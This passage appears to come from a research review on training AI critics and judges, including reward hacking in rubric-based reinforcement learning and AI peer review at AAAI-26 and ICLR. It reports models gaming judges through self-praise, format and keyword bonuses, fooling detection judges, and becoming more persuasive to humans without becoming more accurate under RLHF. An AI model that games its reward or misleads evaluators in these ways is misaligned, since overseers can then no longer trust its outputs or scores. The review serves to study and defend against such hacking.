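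In the first test, the models wrote short biographies, and the validator checked the disputed claim against Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact in every biography instead reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks rather than 77,000. A reward model that scored whole biographies reached 72.3%.

The researchers then varied the validator and the critic, using average facts per biography from a smaller model:

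| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Critic stays fixed | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic trains too | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Without an informative validator, the generator learned nothing useful from the contest. A biased judge could be worse than a random one, because random verdicts don't favour any particular kind of false objection.

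Training with the fixed critic produced equally accurate biographies, but with fewer facts. By the sixteenth round, about 81% of the claims the fixed critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. After training with the fixed critic, 17.5% of the facts in the test biographies were wrong. If the training biographies had a similar error rate, the fixed critic was finding errors about as often as random guessing would, and the trained critic about twice as often.

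In a second experiment, on code, the critic proposed test cases. The share that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds with a fixed critic and stayed above 39% with a trained one. The final programs solved 92.1% of problems on the HumanEval benchmark with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems out of 164. These results fit Arcadia Alignment's suspicion that training the critic helps only after the generator has adapted to a fixed one. But they depend on Wikipedia and test cases, which aren't available for conceptual questions.

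### CoNL: letting the group decide

Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, replace the validator with the opinion of a group. In their method, CoNL, four copies of one model take on different personas, such as a formalist and a sceptic, and go through four rounds:

1. Each copy answers the question.
2. Each ranks the answers without seeing the others' rankings, and writes critiques.
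3. Each revises or defends its own answer.
4. Each ranks the final answers.

A statistical model turns each set of rankings into a score V for every answer. A critic i that criticised the answers in the set T earns

r(i) = Σ max(0, V_final(k) − V_initial(k)),

summed over the answers k in T. This is the revision test with the group as judge. The initial rankings earn no reward, because otherwise a critic could rank an answer low at first to make its later rise look bigger. Separate rewards go to answers that the group ranks highly and to final rankings that agree with the majority.

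The formula can reward a persuasive but wrong critique in several ways. For example, a critic may wrongly ask for memorisation checks in the honesty proposal. The group, like any judge of revisions, may still prefer the version with a redundant paragraph on those checks, and the critic is then rewarded.

The reward formula also doesn't depend on the content of each critique. In one of Sui and Hooi's examples, an answer's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71 after an agent pointed out a counting error, which earned that agent 0.28. Any other agent that criticised the same answer would have earned the same 0.28, even for a false objection. Because the reward can't go below zero, an agent isn't penalised for a critique that ruins a good answer (c = 0 in the break-even model).

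Sui and Hooi reply that an author can defend a correct answer, and that the others will see the defence before they vote. In another of their examples, an agent attacked a correct proof with invalid reasoning, the proof's score fell only from 0.82 to 0.80, and the attacker earned nothing. This works when the group can tell who is right. But the author's reward is the group's final score for its answer, so if it expects the group to side with the critic, it has no reason to defend itself, and adding a harmless paragraph may be safer.

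The experiments used mathematics, science and programming problems, and used the answer keys only for testing. CoNL raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 70.5% to 87.1%. Training with a similar conversation but rewarding agreement with the majority answer reached 78.8%. Without the reward for critiques, CoNL reached 83.5%, and the rank correlation between the group's scores and the correctness of the answers fell from 0.78 to 0.55. The model trained on problems from the same benchmarks used to test it, though without seeing the answers.

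After training, the process corrected 82.4% of wrong answers on DeepMath and spoiled 3.1% of right ones. On the harder AIME 2025 competition problems, it corrected 41.2% and spoiled 9.4%. These results are good, but they measure damaged answers rather than false critiques, so a false critique that led to a pointless addition would not show up. Sui and Hooi also assume that the group's opinion tracks quality before training starts. That is reasonable for mathematics, where these models can spot many errors, but much less certain for the kind of argument where a fluent objection about a hidden "ought" fooled a judge model.

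### Training on human approval

The danger remains when the judges are human. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on human approval can make a model more convincing to people without making it more accurate, so evaluators accept more of its wrong answers. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a study of manipulation in models that process images, notes that the 2024 researchers named this effect "U-Sophistry".

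No one seems to have run a direct replication with human evaluators since. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a fix, hindsight simulation, in which evaluators give feedback in light of an answer's simulated consequences. This suits advice about what to buy better than philosophy, because a mistaken objection to an argument about consciousness may never have a consequence that reveals the mistake.

### When the judged score and real quality part

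Most of the newer evidence comes from experiments with judge models that apply rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how a judge's error rate changes as another model is trained against it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They checked the judge's verdicts against those of a panel of three frontier models.

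On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini as the judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the criteria and wrongly gave credit for 10.3%. When the judge gave new credit for criteria during training, all three panel members rejected 39% of these credits early on and 65% by the end. In science, this share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

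The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. All of these would help a bad critic. For example, a judge that only matches topics would credit an objection that mentions the right premise but misreads it.

Real quality tends to peak well before the judge's score does. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same judge. A stronger judge's score for the model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. For science answers, the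 stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by more than 21 points by step 600.

Models in training start to exploit some of a judge's weaknesses later than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. It tended to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. A critic would therefore probably learn early to overuse habits common in good critiques, such as quoting the text or naming a hidden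 assumption.

Self-praise can also work on a judge that nobody has tampered with. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned credit by claiming that their answers were correct. After 600 steps in one run, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases, and GRPO could learn nothing from the rubric in those cases.

A better judge helps only partly when the rubric is incomplete. According to judges that didn't use the rubric, overall quality still fell after training with GPT-OSS-120B, though roughly half as much as after training with GPT-4o-mini. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90%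 of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to checking correctness or to things an answer should avoid. A rubric for critics with the same balance would reward the number of objections far more than it penalised false ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, reports that models trained against judges that reason before answering also learned to fool the stronger judge that researchers used to detect hacking. These models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. The review also describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models. A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

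### Comparing the defences

The table gives measured effects where they exist. The rows come from different experiments, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. For dropout, reweighting and early stopping, the numbers are the stronger judge's scores in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the peak score.

| Defence | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
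| Stronger training judge, best HealthBench score | 0.293 | 0.316 |
| Stopping at the peak, medicine | 28.2% | 31.2% |
| Stopping at the peak, science | 50.4% | 67.5% |
| Dropping about half the criteria at each step, medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Dropping about half the criteria at each step, science | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Giving more weight to criteria that separate the answers, medicine | 28.2% | 27.0% |
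| Majority vote of three judges instead of the best one, accuracy | 60.4% | 57.1% |

Early stopping had the largest effect. The figures slightly overstate it, because the stronger judge was used both to find the peak and to measure the score there. In science, though, early stopping still prevented far more of the decline in score than dropout did.

Dropout removes a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. All answers to a question are graded on the same shortened rubric, which keeps the comparison fair. The method slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and it would be risky for critics because it could remove the criterion that covers whether the flaw exists. Without that criterion in the earlier rubric for the honesty proposal, the correct critique A would score 0.89 and the mistaken critique B would score 1.00, even if the judge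 recognises that B is wrong. A developer would have to exempt correctness from dropout.

The evidence for mixed judges is weaker. If three judges each accept a given false objection 10% of the time, independently, a majority of them accepts it only 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't help if they all share the same misconception. The panel in the table comes from *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared judges on ratings of chatbot conversations. One of the panel's three members did no better than chance, which helps explain why the vote was less accurate than the best judge alone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges as the training reward and treats their disagreement as part of the signal. It finds that the choice of judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same, so relying on a single judge is risky. That finding doesn't show how much a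 mixed panel reduces hacking.

A second judge is still useful as a check. When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model with a rubric, the model's score from the training judge rose by 0.039. Its score on fresh answers from another company's judge rose by 0.023, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Rebuttal rounds helped in two of Arcadia Alignment's three domains and hurt in the third. They seem most promising where the reply can quote something the judge can check, such as the honesty proposal's restriction to newer evaluations. *OPD Before RL* similarly requires its judge to quote supporting text before giving credit for a criterion about content.

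In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, penalising the model for drifting from its starting point restored the appropriateness of its medical answers only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

*CARE* (2026) describes fresh human feedback as the standard remedy when a model learns to exploit its reward, but says it is slow and expensive. It proposes rewriting the rubric during training instead, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It is unknown how much fresh expert labels would help a critic. RLAC's results suggest that an evaluator updated as the model trains is better than a fixed one, but those updates came from a reliable validator.

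Early stopping needs a warning sign that doesn't come from the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* finds one in the model's probabilities. The researchers have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's requirements, and training can stop when the gap stops shrinking. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. However, the panel used the same rubric, so this method can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Wang, Hao and colleagues instead had an AI agent read the training logs, and it flagged all six of their hacked runs.

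For a critic of arguments, the most trustworthy sign would be an expert's ratings of new critiques. Rating 50 critiques at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours, so six such checks during a 600-step run would take about 50 hours and cost $5,000 at the rate assumed earlier. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two checks has a margin of error of about 0.12. The checks would therefore reveal a collapse like the one in science but miss a smaller decline like the one in medicine. The developer could also use the ratings to retrain the judge, but would need to hold some back, because ratings used for retraining are no longer an independent check on the judge.

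## AI reviewers in use at conferences

New expert ratings are expensive, but conferences now send AI critiques to thousands of people who already know the papers. Their reactions would be a cheap source of reward if those reactions depended on whether the objections were correct.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that reviewed its submissions in late 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Producing them took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

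OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in stages. It examined each paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the support for the main point), then its presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check results and mathematics, and search the web to assess significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

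The checks that followed mostly concerned form and conduct. A second model looked for offensive or biased language, clues to authors' identities, and missing sections. People then inspected the reviews it flagged. This model had no access to the papers, so it couldn't check whether an objection was correct. The team also checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found one mistake, a wrong venue.

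### What authors and reviewers said

A voluntary survey drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they thought AI reviews were better than human ones at identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points they hadn't considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49). But they thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38), make technical errors (0.22) and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). A reviewer that raises more objections could easily do better on the first group of statements and worse on the second, much as CriticGPT caught more bugs but also invented more when it wrote longer critiques.

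These averages mix two groups of people in different proportions. Authors gave 29% of the responses about AI reviews and 65% of those about human reviews, and reviewers and more senior committee members gave the rest. If authors rated every review at 0 and committee members rated every review at 1, AI reviews would come out 0.37 points ahead although nobody preferred them. This makes the pooled figures hard to interpret, but it can't explain the whole result, because Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences among authors than among committee members.

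Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. The survey also included a question on whether the AI reviews were harmful, but the written analysis gives no figures for the answers. Some respondents worried in their comments that AI reviews could mislead decision-makers, encourage authors to write for AI preferences and weaken people's reviewing skills.

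The most common complaint in the 320 usable written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Commenters also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors or misreadings, and a shallow understanding of the field. The most common praise was for turning criticisms into concrete suggestions for revision.

### The pilot's test of error detection

Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review. Two people checked 35 of the planted errors to see whether a reviewer should report them.

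| Type of error | Found with single prompt | Found by full system | Checked errors that both people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| **All** | **43%** | **64%** | **22 of 35** |

Working in stages clearly helped. However, the two people agreed that 9 of the 35 errors were too minor to report and disagreed about another 4. A critic rewarded for finding all such errors would learn some of the nitpicking that survey respondents disliked. The test also had no clean copies, so it couldn't measure false positives.

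The full system lost some correct objections before the final reviews. Its significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

At ICLR 2025, an AI system criticised the reviews instead of the papers. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for optional feedback, which only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted reviewers to make vague comments specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions and flagged unprofessional remarks.

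Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words, and control reviews by 7. Reviews revised after feedback grew by 80 words, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to revise.

Thakkar and colleagues picked 100 revised reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Two AI researchers compared these with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Reviewers in the whole trial adopted only about 18% of suggestions, so the 89% can't be generalized to all of them. Some of the preference may also be due to the revised reviews being longer. The feedback had no significant effect on which papers the conference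 accepted.

Adopting a suggestion doesn't always improve an objection. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. After feedback that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer replaced the answered question with a new one about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only one kind of visual task, then added two questions copied word for word from the feedback. Both changes count as adopted suggestions, so a reward for adoption would have rewarded both.

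The system rarely challenged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because it had to be certain of the error and quote the paper to prove it. Most of its feedback was requests for more specific wording, which a reviewer can supply even if the objection is wrong.

### The objections that models repeat

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, August 2026) compared human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with reviews of the same papers by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It sorted the weaknesses raised in the reviews into 14 themes. The models complained more often than the human reviewers about missing or weak baselines (the existing methods that a new method should beat) and less often about neglect of computing costs.

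Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, searched reviews of 50 ICLR papers for stock phrases that would fit almost any machine learning paper, such as requests for real-world datasets or a study of "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much the results depend on the chosen settings). Llama 4 Scout used each phrase in 9 to 37 of its 50 reviews, and GPT-5 used none in more than 8, so the use of stock phrases evidently varies a lot between models. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews. GPT-5's most common phrase was about twice as frequent per review as the most common human one, but GPT-5's reviews were more than seven times as long.

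AI reviewers also ask for more work than human reviewers do. In the same study, which included 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, AI reviewers requested an action for 97% to 100% of the weaknesses they raised, while human reviewers did so for 69%. Between 52% and 61% of the AI reviewers' requests were for new experiments or analyses, compared with 36% of the human reviewers' requests.

Different models also tend to raise the same points. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of those from two human reviewers. Asking several models for reviews therefore adds fewer new objections than asking several people.

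### Why an objection that fits any paper is hard to mark wrong

No paper compares its method with every alternative, so a critic can write "the paper needs more baselines" after reading only the title, and another baseline would nearly always add something. The critic may still be wrong to imply that the omission matters, and judging that requires knowing what the paper claims and what its field expects.

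In one case from Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the objection irrelevant, because research groups at CERN keep such material internally and journals don't expect them to publish it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-quality study hadn't corrected for a known bias, but the expert refuted this by citing the lines that describe the correction.

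The first kind of mistake came up more often. Of the experts' 260 comments on weaknesses in AI reviews, 54 said the review ignored the field's norms, 46 said its demands were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope, and only 37 said it called something missing that the paper contained. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which reuses these expert ratings to test automatic fact-checking, notes that many of the criticisms the experts rejected were errors of judgement rather than fact, so a fact-checker would let them through.

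A critic in training could learn to exploit this. For example, it might claim that the honesty proposal ignores memorisation. If a judge refutes this by quoting the proposal's restriction to newer evaluations, the critic can switch to saying that the authors "should discuss memorisation in more depth". No quotation refutes that, and the judge may accept it as reasonable advice.

One remedy would be to reward each objection by how often a judge accepts it for the paper it was written about, minus how often the judge accepts it when it is attached to other papers from the same field. In an invented example, a judge accepts a request for more baselines 70% of the time on its own paper and 65% of the time on others, so the request would earn 0.05. An objection to a particular equation, accepted 60% of the time on its own paper and 5% on others, would earn 0.55.

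Like Robertson's reward for specific critiques, this would penalise stock complaints but not convincing misreadings. It could also penalise correct objections to errors that a whole field shares, which are among the most valuable objections a critic of alignment research could make. For example, the doubt about whether existing evaluations measure honesty applies to every plan that relies on them, so a critic would earn little for raising it if the comparison papers were other such plans.

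### Usefulness, action and correctness

Deployments like these can yield three signals: whether people say a critique was useful, whether they act on it, and whether its objections are later found to be right. AAAI-26 asked people whether the reviews were useful. It also asked committee members whether the review had changed their view, so its evidence of action is self-reported. ICLR recorded whether reviewers revised their reviews. Neither study established whether the objections were right.

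The share of people who call AI reviews useful depends on who answers the survey. The 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. If people who found the reviews useful were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 53.9% who called them useful would correspond to about 37% of all participants. If they were half as likely, it would correspond to about 70%. Interviews have similar limits. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used surveys and interviews to study how reviewers responded to AI feedback in a live review process, but reviewers' opinions of a tool can't show whether their objections became more accurate.

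Authors' wish to be accepted also distorts their ratings of reviews. In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, authors marked down reviews that recommended rejection, even though their ratings had no effect on any decision. At AAAI-26, human reviewers rated the papers while the AI gave no verdict, so authors had less reason to resent the AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues found that authors considered the AI reviews more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, but a thorough review can still be inaccurate.

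In 2026, ICML, another machine learning conference, offered authors AI feedback on their papers before submission. The conference says such feedback lets authors fix theoretical gaps and run new experiments. One author praised it for letting authors deal with issues that reviewers might question. As with rebuttals, the wish to head off reviewers' questions gives authors a reason to act even on mistaken objections.

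The best evidence on whether AI reviewers' criticisms are correct comes from outside the conferences. Kim and colleagues had scientists with no paper of their own at stake rate individual criticisms. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Correct AI criticisms were more often significant than correct human ones. AI criticisms that no human had raised were correct about as often (82%) as those that matched a human one (84%), so rewarding similarity to human reviews would give too little credit to many good objections.

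A judge model might supply such verdicts more cheaply. On the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But if both scientists accepted criticisms equally often, their agreement statistics imply that they accepted about 89%. A judge that called every criticism correct would then have done just as well, so this result doesn't show that the model can recognise an incorrect criticism.

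A conference could afford to compare authors' concessions with independent experts' verdicts, as proposed earlier. Experts would need about 48 hours to judge 300 objections drawn at random from the conference's AI reviews, at nine and a half minutes each. This would cost $4,750 at the rate assumed earlier. If 16% of the objections were wrong, the sample would contain about 48 false ones, enough to estimate, to within about 14 percentage points, how often authors accept a false objection.
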